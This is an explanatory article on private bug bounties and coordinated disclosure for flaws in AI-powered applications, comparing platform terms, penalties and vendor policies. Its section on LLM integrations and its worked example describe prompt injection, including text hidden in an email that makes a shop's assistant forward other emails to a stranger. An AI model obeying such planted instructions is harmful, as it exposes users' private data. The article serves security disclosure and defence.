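# Private bug bounties and responsible disclosure for flaws in AI-powered applications

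## How vulnerability reporting works, and what a language model adds

A bug bounty programme is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws in its products. Some programmes are open to anyone. In a private programme, the organisation picks the researchers, and the programme's existence and their findings stay confidential by default. Companies first set up bug bounty programmes for websites and conventional software. Many of those products now contain a large language model (LLM), a system that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, so reports about chat assistants and AI agents arrive through the same channels as reports about login pages. The reporting process long predates these models and suits some AI flaws better than others.

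### Who takes part, and what happens to a report

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists five main roles in coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD): finder, reporter, vendor, deployer and coordinator. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a US-funded centre that helps researchers and companies handle vulnerabilities. In a bug bounty, the researcher is normally both finder and reporter. The vendor is the programme owner, the organisation whose products the researcher tests and which decides on validity, payment and disclosure. Researchers often report through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme and may also do the triage, the first review of whether a report is valid, new and in scope, and how severe the flaw is. The deployer is whoever has to put the fix in place. Users do this for a phone app, while the programme owner does it for an online service, and users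 of the service may never learn that anything changed.

An AI product usually has a further participant, the supplier, which is the company that provides the model or some other component.

HackerOne's *Report States* describes how a report moves through the platform. Each report starts as "new". If the programme owner pays for HackerOne's triage service, the platform's staff check the report and pass it to the owner's team, which reviews it again and decides the severity. The report becomes "triaged" once the team has validated it and sent it to its engineers, and HackerOne tells its users to treat the flaw as live and reproducible while the report has that label. Once the engineers have a fix, the researcher can retest the flaw. The report becomes "resolved" if the fix works and returns to "triaged" if it doesn't.

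Owners close many reports without marking them resolved. They can label a report "informative", which means the information is valid but calls for no action, often because the owner accepts the risk. They can also close it as a duplicate, as not applicable or as spam. These labels affect the researcher's reputation score on HackerOne, where a resolved report adds seven points, a "not applicable" one subtracts five and spam subtracts ten.

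A bounty report can be marked "resolved" without ever being published, although CERT/CC treats public awareness as a separate phase of vulnerability disclosure. Some software owners make publication part of their process. Under *HackerOne Process*, the software company GitLab's handbook for its staff, HackerOne's triagers validate a report, GitLab's team takes it over, and GitLab discloses the issue 90 days after releasing the patch.

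### Disclosure programmes and bounties

A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) is a published channel, with rules, for reporting flaws, usually without payment. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected the policies of 264 AI vendors. They counted a document as a bug bounty if it offered money, as a VDP if it set out the scope and rules for submitting vulnerabilities, and as a security contact if it was only an address and a few lines of text. Ninety-six of the vendors had none of these. The sample left out companies that only install an AI chatbot on their websites, so the figure cannot show how well that large group handles reports.

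In *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, a post on HackerOne's site, Matthews describes vulnerability disclosure programmes (VDPs) as giving wide coverage and bounties as encouraging targeted testing. A company might accept unpaid reports about all its web domains and pay only for flaws in a few applications. Organisations that want reports only from partners or customers can run a private VDP.

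Owners usually keep a bounty private to limit their workload. HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs* explains that every programme on the platform starts private and may stay so indefinitely. It warns that report volumes can rise five- to tenfold when a programme opens to the public, though it gives no data for that figure. It suggests that an owner invite more than 100 researchers and receive ten reports before going public. Matthews adds reasons to stay private for the long term, such as sensitive systems, unreleased products, or a need for specialist skills. Cisco, the network equipment maker, describes most of its bounties as private. By contrast, under the rules in the software company Atlassian's *Bug bounty going public*, new programmes for apps on its marketplace start private and go public after a ramp-up of up to six months.

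Governments have mostly focused on the public channel. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and four partner agencies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The agencies want every supplier (what bounty platforms would call the programme owner) to publish a disclosure policy open to anyone, and they advise against blanket restrictions such as non-disclosure agreements. They treat bounties as optional and ask suppliers to check that an outside bounty service does not use a non-disclosure agreement to prohibit coordinated disclosure. Private programmes, which are confidential by default, fit poorly with that advice.

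### From full disclosure to coordinated disclosure

Once a flaw is known to someone, there are several things that person and the vendor can do with the knowledge. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* separates them as follows:

- **No disclosure.** Those who know keep everything private, sometimes under a non-disclosure agreement. Vendors may want to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and some finders hope that attackers will never notice the flaw. Data on how this turns out are scarce, since the flaws are by definition out of sight.
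- **Private disclosure.** The vendor tells only its own customers.
- **Limited disclosure.** The public learns enough to take precautions, but not the technical details or the working demonstration.
- **Full disclosure.** Everything comes out, typically including code that exploits the flaw, and in some cases without any warning to the vendor.

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports a flaw to the vendor privately, the vendor gets time to repair it, and publication follows a fix or an agreed period. The period of agreed silence is called the embargo.

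The procedure grew out of a long dispute over when to publish vulnerabilities. CERT/CC began work in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet. In 1993 critics of its methods started Bugtraq, a mailing list that published vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that it warns potential victims and is the only reliable way to make companies improve their security. Vendors replied that it helps attackers exploit flaws before anyone has a patch.

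In *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, Christey and Wysopal (2002) proposed a formal disclosure procedure and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The procedure gave vendors and reporters duties at each phase from discovery to follow-up. Its definition of a vulnerability included any "behavior, output, outcome or event" that could raise risk, which is broad enough to cover a chatbot's answers. Fisher (2002) reported in *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* that the pair withdrew the draft within weeks. But its phases look similar to those in CERT/CC's present guide.

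The word "responsible" caused trouble because it seemed to put the burden on the researcher. Microsoft replaced it with "coordinated" in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), said that finders and vendors share responsibility, and conceded that the practice had hardly changed. It also argued from its own experience that attacks become significantly more likely once details are public, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Today Bugcrowd's *What is Responsible Disclosure?* treats the two terms as synonyms and identifies an ignored report as the most common reason for a researcher to go public instead.

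### The parts of an LLM integration

An LLM integration is the part of an application that sends data to a language model and uses its output. Suppose an online shop adds an assistant that answers questions about orders. The customer types a message into a chat window, the user interface, and the browser sends it to a server that the shop runs. This server, often called a proxy, holds the secret key for the shop's account with the model supplier. The proxy assembles the text for the model, starting with the system prompt, which contains the shop's instructions and which the customer normally does not see. It then adds any documents that the software has retrieved as relevant, such as the returns policy or the customer's past emails, followed by the customer's message.

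The proxy sends all of this to the supplier, whose model sends text back. That text may be an answer or a request to use a tool, which is a function in the shop's software that looks up an order, sends an email or issues a refund. The shop's code runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

Things can go wrong at each point.

| Part | Flaw that can arise there | Where the fault lies |
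|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Missing authentication: strangers can send requests on the shop's account | Ordinary software |
| System prompt | System prompt leakage: the model's answer reveals the hidden instructions | Model behaviour, made worse if developers put secrets in the prompt |
| Customer's message | Direct prompt injection: the person typing overrides the shop's instructions | Model behaviour |
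| Retrieved documents | Indirect prompt injection: an attacker plants instructions in content that the model will process | Model behaviour, plus the choice of what to retrieve |
| Stored chats, caches and search indexes | Leakage between users: one customer receives another's data | Usually ordinary software |
| Tools | Unsafe tool use: the model triggers an action that it should not have been able to trigger | Both |

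Indirect injection can harm a user who has done nothing unusual. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that make the assistant act against the person who asks for a summary of it. In direct injection, a customer gets the assistant to ignore its instructions, but may gain little beyond what that customer could already see. The damage from indirect injection depends on the assistant's tools. An assistant that can only write text might give a false summary, while one that can send messages might forward the whole inbox.

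The best-known catalogue of such weaknesses is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a non-profit security community. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the top three risks in the 2026 edition, in order, as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which is OWASP's name for the problem behind unsafe tool use. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the edition also renames system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure", to cover any background text that an attacker can get the model to repeat.

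OWASP's ranking combines expert opinion with records of real incidents, and the two do not always agree. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* pointed out the gap for the top entry, prompt injection. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity sees a much closer match for excessive agency. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) quoted him in its announcement, and Zenity backs the project. Missing authentication has no entry of its own. It is a familiar web flaw, and a researcher who finds it on an AI proxy can report it as they would on any other proxy.

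### Software flaws and model behaviour

Security staff and AI safety researchers use overlapping words for what goes wrong. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, defines four of these terms. A *flaw*, the broadest term, is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An *incident* is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* have the same core meaning, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and differ mainly in who uses them. Safety engineers use the first term, and security professionals use the second for threats to software.

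An assistant that sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of medicine has a flaw and poses a hazard, even with no attacker involved. It becomes an incident when someone takes the dose and falls ill. The unguarded proxy is clearly a vulnerability. People disagree about whether jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse, count as vulnerabilities, and many bounty programmes will not pay for them.

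Piao and colleagues describe two views on whether AI vulnerabilities differ from those in other software. One holds that they are special because they exploit rules that a model has inferred from data, whereas older flaws lie in instructions that a programmer wrote. The other looks only at outcomes, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model. The outcome view is persuasive for deciding whether to accept a report, but it helps less afterwards, because the mechanism determines how the flaw can be proved and whether it can be removed.

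Flaws in AI-powered applications are harder to prove because model behaviour varies between runs. Most applications let the model choose partly at random among likely next words, and suppliers also update their models, so an attack that works in the morning may fail that afternoon even though nobody has fixed the flaw. *Building Trust* (2024) concludes that a problem in a model needs measuring against statistical standards before anyone treats it as significant, and proposes a public numbering scheme for such hazards, separate from the existing one for security vulnerabilities (CVE). Bounty platforms expect simpler proof. HackerOne uses the label "not applicable" for reports without a valid, reproducible issue, so a researcher whose attack succeeds one time in ten could lose reputation for a real finding if the triager gives up after two tries.

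Some weaknesses can also be reduced but not removed. Prompt injection is usually compared with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a careless application runs them. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model has no such boundary, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The centre therefore thinks prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. The Record, a security news site, quoted the centre's advice to treat the problem as a "residual risk" and manage it through careful design, which may mean limiting what the system does. The shop, for example, could let the assistant draft refunds but have a person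 approve them. HackerOne's "resolved" label is meant for flaws that can no longer be reproduced, so an owner who has cut an attack's success rate from 50% to 1% has no obvious label to use.

Finally, the faulty part may belong to another company. CERT/CC notes that this is already common in conventional software, since many firms build products from other firms' components. The shop controls its proxy, its prompt and its tools, but it cannot retrain the model. Other products built on the same model may share the weakness. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude models, which people use through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told them that a useful report has to identify the model, the version and the access route, yet most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the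 rest to a free-text box. If a researcher reports a model flaw to the shop in confidence, the company that can repair it may not find out.

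## What a researcher agrees to on joining a private programme

A researcher who accepts an invitation to a private programme agrees to keep flaws secret before anyone has found them. HackerOne's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes acceptance as an agreement never to disclose any bug submitted to that programme, and the platform repeats this condition on every private invitation. The agreement applies whether or not a report earns a bounty.

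A researcher who joins a private programme agrees to the platform's general terms, its code of conduct, and the programme owner's own policy. On HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, the owner's policy can override the general terms where the two conflict, so an owner can be more generous or stricter than the platform's defaults.

### HackerOne's rules for publishing a report

Suppose a researcher has found an indirect prompt injection in the online shop's assistant: text hidden in one email makes the assistant forward other emails to a stranger. The shop runs its bounty on HackerOne, and the researcher would like to write about the flaw. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* (version 1.3, 27 July 2026), the answer depends on a few questions, which are easiest to take in this order:

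1. Is the programme private? If so, strict non-disclosure applies by default. HackerOne tells researchers who intend any form of public disclosure to stay out of private programmes altogether.
2. Has the shop closed the report? Neither side can request publication until it has.
3. Which disclosure setting did the shop choose?
   - Under the default setting, called simply "Disclosure", a resolved report becomes public within 30 days if neither side objects. A report closed under any other label, such as "informative" or "duplicate", needs the agreement of both sides.
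   - Under "Mutual Agreement", the shop has to approve the request. If it ignores the request, the report stays private, subject to a last resort after 180 days.
   - Under "Disabled", nobody may publish any report, whatever its label. The researcher can still ask, but a refusal and a failure to answer have the same effect.

The 30 days run from the request for publication, according to HackerOne's *Disclosure*, an older help page. The page also limits the "Disabled" setting to private programmes. Whoever requests publication chooses a full or limited version of the report. The full version contains the description of the flaw, the attachments and all comments except the owner's internal ones. The limited version has only a summary and a timeline. The owner can change the version before agreeing to the request.

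If a difficult repair needs more than thirty days, HackerOne requires the report to stay private for longer and encourages the owner to keep talking to the researcher, but sets no maximum. As an exception, it lets the owner, but not the researcher, immediately publish instructions for fixing a flaw if the owner has evidence that attackers are already using it or that harm to the public is imminent.

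### The 180-day last resort

As a last resort, the researcher may publish the report if the shop has not responded to a formal disclosure request for 180 days and the researcher has followed up at least once every 30 days. The published text must leave out other people's confidential or personal information. The shop can rule out such publication in its programme policy.

This rule helps researchers less than it first appears to. It applies only if the company doesn't respond, so a one-line refusal on day 179 keeps the report private. The 180 days also start only when the researcher makes a formal request, which they cannot do while the report is open. A company may be acting in good faith when it leaves a prompt injection report open for two years to try one filter after another, but the 180 days still will not have started.

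An earlier version of the rule was broader. *The Disclosure Gap*, a comparison of five bounty platforms by the anonymous researcher binreaper, quotes HackerOne's 2019 text, which also covered owners "unable or unwilling" to give a timeline for disclosure. That wording could have covered an owner who answered every message but would never name a date. Under the 2026 wording, such an owner would count as having responded. The comparison relies on the 2019 text throughout, so its description of HackerOne as the most generous platform on this point deserves somewhat less weight.

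HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* is also in tension with its disclosure standards. The code requires explicit approval from the programme's team before any details of a flaw become public, whatever the report's label. Read literally, that would rule out both publication by default after 30 days and the last resort, since the owner has approved neither. The standards are not meant to contradict the code, which forbids a researcher to publish early even when a fix is in place. A researcher who plans to rely on an owner's silence would be wise to get HackerOne's support staff to confirm the position in writing.

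A researcher who accepts an invitation to a private programme agrees to non-disclosure, and only the programme's owner can relax that condition. The researcher can therefore hardly rely on public disclosure as a last resort.

### What counts as disclosure

The platforms define disclosure much more broadly than publishing an article with the exploit in it. HackerOne includes social media posts, press interviews and conversation. It also bars researchers from disclosing a private programme's existence, name, scope or bounty structure, messages from its staff, or any other detail that could identify it. A researcher who tells a friend that a shop pays for prompt injection reports through a private programme has broken the rule, unless the friend works for HackerOne or belongs to the same programme.

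Confidentiality also limits who can help. Two invited researchers may work together, but neither may describe the target to someone who hasn't been invited. HackerOne tells a researcher who wants to bring in someone else to ask through the contact address in the programme's policy, or through support, before naming the programme to that person. Testing an AI assistant can call for unusual combinations of skill, such as a web security specialist and someone who knows how models respond to instructions in different languages. The owner has to approve such a partnership before the second person can be told what the target is.

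Under Bugcrowd's *Code of Conduct*, updated in November 2025, researchers may use generative AI only in ways that keep findings and customer data confidential. A researcher who pastes a private report into a public chatbot to improve the English could therefore breach confidentiality without meaning to publish anything. Bugcrowd also forbids uploading a video of the attack to a public site such as YouTube. Researchers often record such videos as proof, and might upload one just to send the triage team a link.

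HackerOne says its disclosure rules are not meant to conflict with any legal right to report to specific agencies, and an owner's preference should not affect this exception. The protection it offers depends on the country and the law in question. It does not give researchers general permission to warn customers, journalists or other companies that use the same model.

### Why rejected reports stay confidential

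A researcher agrees to keep a report confidential even if the programme's owner rejects it. This can surprise newcomers, who might reasonably think there is nothing left to protect once the owner denies that a vulnerability exists. HackerOne's rules explicitly keep reports marked "informative" or "not applicable" confidential, and a researcher who disagrees with the label still may not publish the report.

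Keeping closed reports confidential is sometimes justified. A report closed as a duplicate or as informative may describe a real flaw that hasn't been fixed. Triage staff also make mistakes, so a report closed as impossible to reproduce may describe a working attack. In a private programme, publishing even a worthless report could reveal that the programme exists and what it covers.

But the rule also gives the owner control over both the verdict and any public discussion of it, which is awkward for AI products. Suppose users can talk the shop's assistant into giving dangerous medical advice, and the shop closes the report, perhaps correctly, because its bounty excludes jailbreaks. The researcher gets no bounty, may lose reputation points, and still can't warn customers about a danger the shop may have underestimated.

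Bugcrowd's disclosure policies also cover submissions that turn out to be out of scope. A researcher who wants to keep the right to publish such a finding can report it directly to the owner instead, and Bugcrowd will help find the right email address. The researcher has to decide this before submitting, which means reading the scope carefully and probably giving up any reward. HackerOne's published rules contain no equivalent advice for private programmes, except that people who cannot accept permanent silence should not take part.

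### Sharing reports inside a private programme

Researchers in a private programme may be able to read each other's reports, even when those reports are kept from the public. On HackerOne, the programme's owner can turn on internal disclosure, which is off by default. Participants can then request that a closed report be made visible only to others in the programme. As with public disclosure, the report can be shared in full or in a limited version.

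Sharing reports helps researchers avoid duplicating work, and a good report may suggest where to look next. For instance, a researcher who reads that the shop's assistant obeyed instructions hidden in emails might try product reviews or uploaded receipts. In *Hacktivity Disclosure for Private Programs*, which announced the feature, product manager Russchen writes that one report shared during a closed trial led other participants to two further flaws that the owner had not known about. This single example, from the company selling the feature, shows that sharing can help, but not how often, because Russchen does not say how many reports were shared in the trial.

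Sharing is also risky, because each additional person who reads about an unfixed or only partly fixed flaw could leak or misuse it. An owner can reduce that risk by choosing the limited version, but it leaves out the detail that would teach other researchers the most.

### How the other platforms compare

Bugcrowd lets programme owners choose between coordinated disclosure, non-disclosure and custom terms. Under coordinated disclosure, according to Bugcrowd's documentation, the owner commits to letting the researcher publish agreed information after a fix, and the two sides settle the date and level of detail. The owner must still give explicit permission in the record of each submission. If the programme's policy is missing or ambiguous, everyone should assume non-disclosure. The researcher may not publish without consent, no matter how much time passes.

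Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* go further on ownership than HackerOne's rules. Researchers assign their "testing results" (information about the vulnerabilities they discover) to Bugcrowd. Where the law does not allow this, they grant Bugcrowd an exclusive and permanent licence instead. Submissions are also the programme owner's confidential information. A researcher who wanted to publish would therefore face obstacles over both confidentiality and ownership.

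Intigriti takes the opposite approach to ownership but restricts publication in much the same way. Under its *Researcher Terms & Conditions*, researchers keep the intellectual property in their reports and give the company a licence to use them for improving its security. They may publish only if the company expressly agrees, and the company may remove parts of the report first.

Intigriti's *Community Code of Conduct* also requires Intigriti's own team to approve any disclosure. This applies to reports of any severity or status, and even to the report's title, the type of flaw and the size of the bounty. The researcher must ask in a comment on the report because the platform has no disclosure feature. It is not entirely clear that Intigriti could block a publication the company had approved, because the terms require agreement only between the company and the researcher, and they prevail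 over the code if the two conflict. Intigriti could argue that an extra condition is not a conflict. Neither document sets a deadline for a reply.

The French platform YesWeHack is harder to compare because its most accessible terms are those for customers. In its *Terms and Conditions* (2025), YesWeHack promises to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its conditions for researchers allow ownership of reports to pass to the customer. binreaper quotes those conditions as transferring ownership when the customer pays the reward and requiring researchers to delete their reports when a programme ends. According to the same comparison, YesWeHack has no procedure for requesting publication.

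"Public" describes who may join a programme, and a public programme can still forbid disclosure. YesWeHack's bounty for flaws in its own website is open to anyone with an account but currently allows no disclosure, even partial. Kiteworks, which sells secure file-transfer software, applies the same ban in its public programme on YesWeHack.

| | HackerOne | Bugcrowd | Intigriti | YesWeHack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
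| Who must agree to publication | The owner, though on the default setting a resolved report can come out if nobody objects | The owner | The company and, under the code of conduct, Intigriti | No request procedure, according to binreaper |
| Deadline that helps the researcher | 30 days on the default setting; 180 days as a last resort | None | None | None, according to binreaper |
| Who owns the report | The researcher, unless the programme's policy differs | Bugcrowd | The researcher | The customer, after payment |
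| Usual penalty for unauthorised disclosure | Final warning, then a permanent ban | Four points, enough for a suspension | From a warning to a permanent ban, plus liability for damages | Five of a researcher's seven points, according to binreaper |

### Penalties

The platforms punish unauthorised disclosure more severely than many kinds of careless testing. Under HackerOne's code of conduct, a first unauthorised disclosure brings a final warning and a second brings a permanent ban. A researcher who disrupts a customer's service through unsafe testing is permanently banned only at the sixth offence, after an educational message, three warnings and a 12-month suspension. HackerOne treats these steps as a guide and can be harsher or more lenient. It can also withhold the reward. Threatening to publish in order to get a bigger bounty may lead to a permanent ban, and outright extortion brings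 one on the first offence.

Under Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards*, each offence adds points:

- revealing that a private programme exists: two points
- threatening to disclose a flaw: three points
- disclosing a flaw without permission: four points

Four points lead to a temporary suspension and five lead to a ban. Someone who mentions a private programme on social media and later threatens to publish a report could be banned within a year without publishing any technical detail. One- and two-point offences normally expire after 12 months, but four-point offences never do. A researcher who has made a single unauthorised disclosure would therefore reach five points by committing a minor offence years later, such as contacting a customer outside the platform. A banned researcher can ask for a review after a year.

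Intigriti decides penalties case by case. A board considers whether the researcher meant to break the rules, how much damage followed and whether it had happened before. It can then issue a warning or restrict invitations, payments or access to the platform. Researchers can appeal every 30 days, and independent experts from the University of Leuven may decide the appeal.

For an individual who earns a few bounties a year on Intigriti, a possible lawsuit is likely to be a greater concern than losing an account. Intigriti's terms make researchers liable for damage caused by a breach of confidentiality, and companies can enforce those terms directly. By default, Belgian law applies and disputes go to the Antwerp courts. Researchers may work under a pseudonym, but Intigriti can reveal their real names when it or a company has reasonable grounds to believe they have broken the rules.

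### Terms at the AI laboratories

AI laboratories have run jailbreak bounties under similar restrictions. They have an extra reason for secrecy because proof that a jailbreak works may include the harmful answer it produced, and the jailbreak may keep working until the laboratory changes its defences.

In August 2024 Anthropic announced a model safety bounty with HackerOne that began by invitation only. It offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's defences on a wide range of forbidden topics, in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants would test a safety system that Anthropic had not yet released. Limiting the programme to invited researchers made sense because the public had no access to the system and fixing it before release would protect everyone.

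OpenAI's biology bounty for its GPT-5 model, which opened for applications in August 2025, had stricter written terms. The company offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that, in a fresh chat, got the model to answer all ten of the company's biology and chemistry safety questions. It invited trusted specialists and vetted other applicants. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

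Such an agreement keeps dangerous instructions from spreading, but it also covers much that is not dangerous. "Findings" would include the conclusion that the defences held up well, or that they failed on seven questions out of ten. Outsiders would want these results to judge the company's safety claims, and could learn them without seeing any prompts. Under the agreement, they have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

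Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks related to cyberattacks through an open channel that requires no non-disclosure agreement. In May 2026 it also made its private security bounty public. Making a bounty public reveals that it exists and lets more people report, but participants may still need permission to publish, as the YesWeHack examples show.

### Do private programmes buy silence?

Critics of private programmes argue that companies use them to pay for silence. Bugcrowd faced a similar charge when Art Manion of CERT/CC asked on Twitter about a passage in its documentation that seemed to recommend non-disclosure to customers. Bugcrowd changed the wording and replied that it favours disclosure. Its public programmes use coordinated disclosure by default, and it tries to talk customers out of non-disclosure but will still run the programme if they insist. In the same reply, Bugcrowd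 said that private bounties default to non-disclosure, with coordinated disclosure as an option.

Bugcrowd's main defence is that much security work has always been confidential. Companies have long hired penetration testers, specialists who attack a system under contract, and normally expect them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. If bounty platforms refused to offer the same terms, some companies would not invite outside researchers, and their flaws would remain. The argument is good when applied to companies that would otherwise do no testing, but poor when applied to those that would have accepted coordinated disclosure if the platform had made it the default. Bugcrowd gives no figures for the size of either group.

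Private programmes also protect security teams from floods of weak reports. The problem is serious enough that HackerOne gives a final warning on the first offence for mass-submitting unverified reports, including those generated with AI. Limiting invitations is a reasonable response, but it does not require permanent secrecy. Programmes usually impose both restrictions, though only the limit on invitations keeps out weak reports. A shop could invite 50 researchers, keep its workload small, and still let them publish after a fix. Bugcrowd strongly recommends coordinated disclosure for ongoing private bounties.

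Giving the owner time to fix the flaw is a better reason for confidentiality, since early publication would help attackers before the owner can protect users. But this justifies only a temporary embargo. For an ordinary software flaw, the embargo can end when the repair works. Prompt injection may never have a working repair, so a researcher who promises to stay silent until the flaw is gone can end up silent indefinitely. It would be better to agree on a publication date than to wait for a repair. Outside the platforms, many coordinators and research teams already use fixed deadlines.

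The case for secrecy is strongest when the report itself is dangerous, such as one containing a prompt that reliably extracts instructions for making a weapon. Such a report may not become safe to publish with time. But the dangerous part is usually the prompt and the answer, so a researcher could redact both and still publish the fact that the defence failed, although somebody has to decide how much detail is safe.

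binreaper makes the fullest case against the platforms' terms. The owner decides whether a report is valid and whether anyone may publish it, while the platform that might step in earns its money from owners. Once a researcher has submitted a report, there is no way to withdraw it and go through an independent coordinator instead. The author wants platforms to set a maximum period of confidentiality, for example 180 days from submission, that applies whatever label the owner chooses. Contested reports would go to an independent reviewer, and platforms would publish figures on how often owners block disclosure.

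Much of this follows from the terms. In its code, HackerOne even asks researchers not to damage a programme's reputation in what they publish. That goes well beyond security, because an accurate account of a company ignoring a serious flaw would damage its reputation, and perhaps should. But the terms show what owners can do, not how often they do it. The comparison contains no count of suppressed reports and no documented case of a serious flaw that stayed open because a platform's rules prevented the person who found it from disclosing it. Confidentiality makes such cases hard to document, so their absence is weak evidence that they are rare. The proposed figures on blocked disclosures would help show how common they are, and platforms could publish them without naming any customer.

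A uniform disclosure deadline is harder to defend for AI flaws. An owner may work hard on a prompt injection and still be unable to remove it, so the deadline might make a working attack public while users remain exposed. A deadline for publishing a limited report, which leaves out how the attack works, would avoid most of that risk. Customers would learn that a shop's assistant can be made to forward their emails, and could decide whether to keep using it, without learning how to attack someone else.

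Joining is voluntary, as defenders of the current terms can fairly point out. HackerOne calls participation entirely optional and states the confidentiality condition in advance. But researchers agree to it before they know what they will find. Keeping quiet about a misconfigured login page is different from keeping quiet about an assistant that exposes private messages, and researchers must agree to both at once. Customers whose messages are at risk have no part in the agreement.

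## Which AI findings programmes accept

The programme owner sets a scope that lists the products researchers may test and the kinds of flaw that can earn a reward. Many owners have never said what they would do with a report about a language model.

### The policies of 264 AI vendors

Piao and colleagues took their 264 AI vendors from nine product lists kept by the research firm Gartner, covering categories such as model providers, AI code assistants and data science platforms, and merged entries for the same company. For each company, they looked for a disclosure policy in security.txt files (a standard place for a website's reporting instructions), on three bounty platforms and through search engines, then checked the company's own website. This produced 168 documents.

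The researchers divided each document into up to 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal terms, and used keywords to find the passages about AI. Forty-eight vendors had such passages, which yielded 422 statements. Two researchers independently classified the same 100 statements and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. One of them then classified the rest. The team also used archived copies to trace changes to the policies since 2018.

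The 96 vendors with no reporting channel make up 36% of the sample. Another 40% ran paid bounties, 16% ran unpaid disclosure programmes, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 18% of all vendors, or 29% of the 168 with a policy document, mentioned AI flaws or products in their policies. Model providers did much better, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel. At the other extreme, 68% of data science and machine learning platforms had no channel.

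Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors, 17%).** These companies tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and explain what qualifies. Another 29 simply add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight keep AI issues out of the bounty but offer an unpaid channel, such as a form or an email address.
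- **Silent (115 vendors, 44%).** These companies accept vulnerability reports but have not updated their policies for AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors, 39%).** These are the 96 companies with no reporting channel, plus seven that explicitly refuse AI reports.

Most companies in the "restrictive" group have no policy, so the name is misleading. Very few vendors have considered AI reports and decided to reject them all, and one that did, the Brazilian bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary. A vendor that doesn't mention AI flaws may also accept more than its policy suggests. The code editor Cursor did not mention them in its policy, yet it has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added OWASP's categories for language models to the list researchers choose from when they submit a report. A researcher can therefore report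 a prompt injection to a company that has never mentioned the subject, without knowing whether the company will accept it.

Only 33 bounty programmes published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Twenty used the same price list for AI and conventional flaws. Of the 13 with separate prices, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional one.

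The study could not measure private programmes. Ten vendors ran programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see, and others may have had private programmes unknown to outsiders. A company might reject jailbreaks in its public programme while paying invited specialists to find them, as OpenAI does.

HackerOne counted 1,121 customer programmes with AI in scope in 2025, an increase of 270%, which implies about 300 the year before. Valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540%. HackerOne sells testing services, so it benefits if demand appears to be growing, but it is also in the best position to count. The programme count shows how many customers let researchers test some AI product, but not which flaws they pay for.

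### Acceptance by type of flaw

The policies that mention AI contain 140 references to particular types of flaw. The table gives the counts and acceptance rates for the main types. The rates are calculated from the counts because the percentages in the paper's introduction and main text differ slightly for some flaws.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
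| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false answers) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These rates cover only the policies that mention each flaw. The ten acceptances of prompt injection are 71% of the 14 mentions, but about 4% of the whole sample. The numbers are so small that if one company changed its position on hallucination, the acceptance rate for that flaw would double. "Harmful or insecure output" also seems to combine two problems, offensive answers and answers containing code that the application then runs, which may be why vendors divide so evenly over it.

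Vendors accepted 91% of the flaws that they defined by a broken security goal, such as access to another customer's data. They were much less consistent when they defined a flaw by an attack on the model, and mostly rejected false answers and jailbreaks. Part of the gap comes from the definitions themselves, since "access to another customer's data" already includes the harm, whereas "prompt injection" names a method that may or may not cause any. This suggests that it helps to state the harm in a report's title. "A stranger can read customers' emails through the assistant" does so, whereas "prompt injection in the shop's assistant" leaves the triager to work it out.

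The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and they change quickly. The earliest reference to AI that the researchers found is from 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. At least 20 companies changed their rules on AI in 2024.

### The security boundary test

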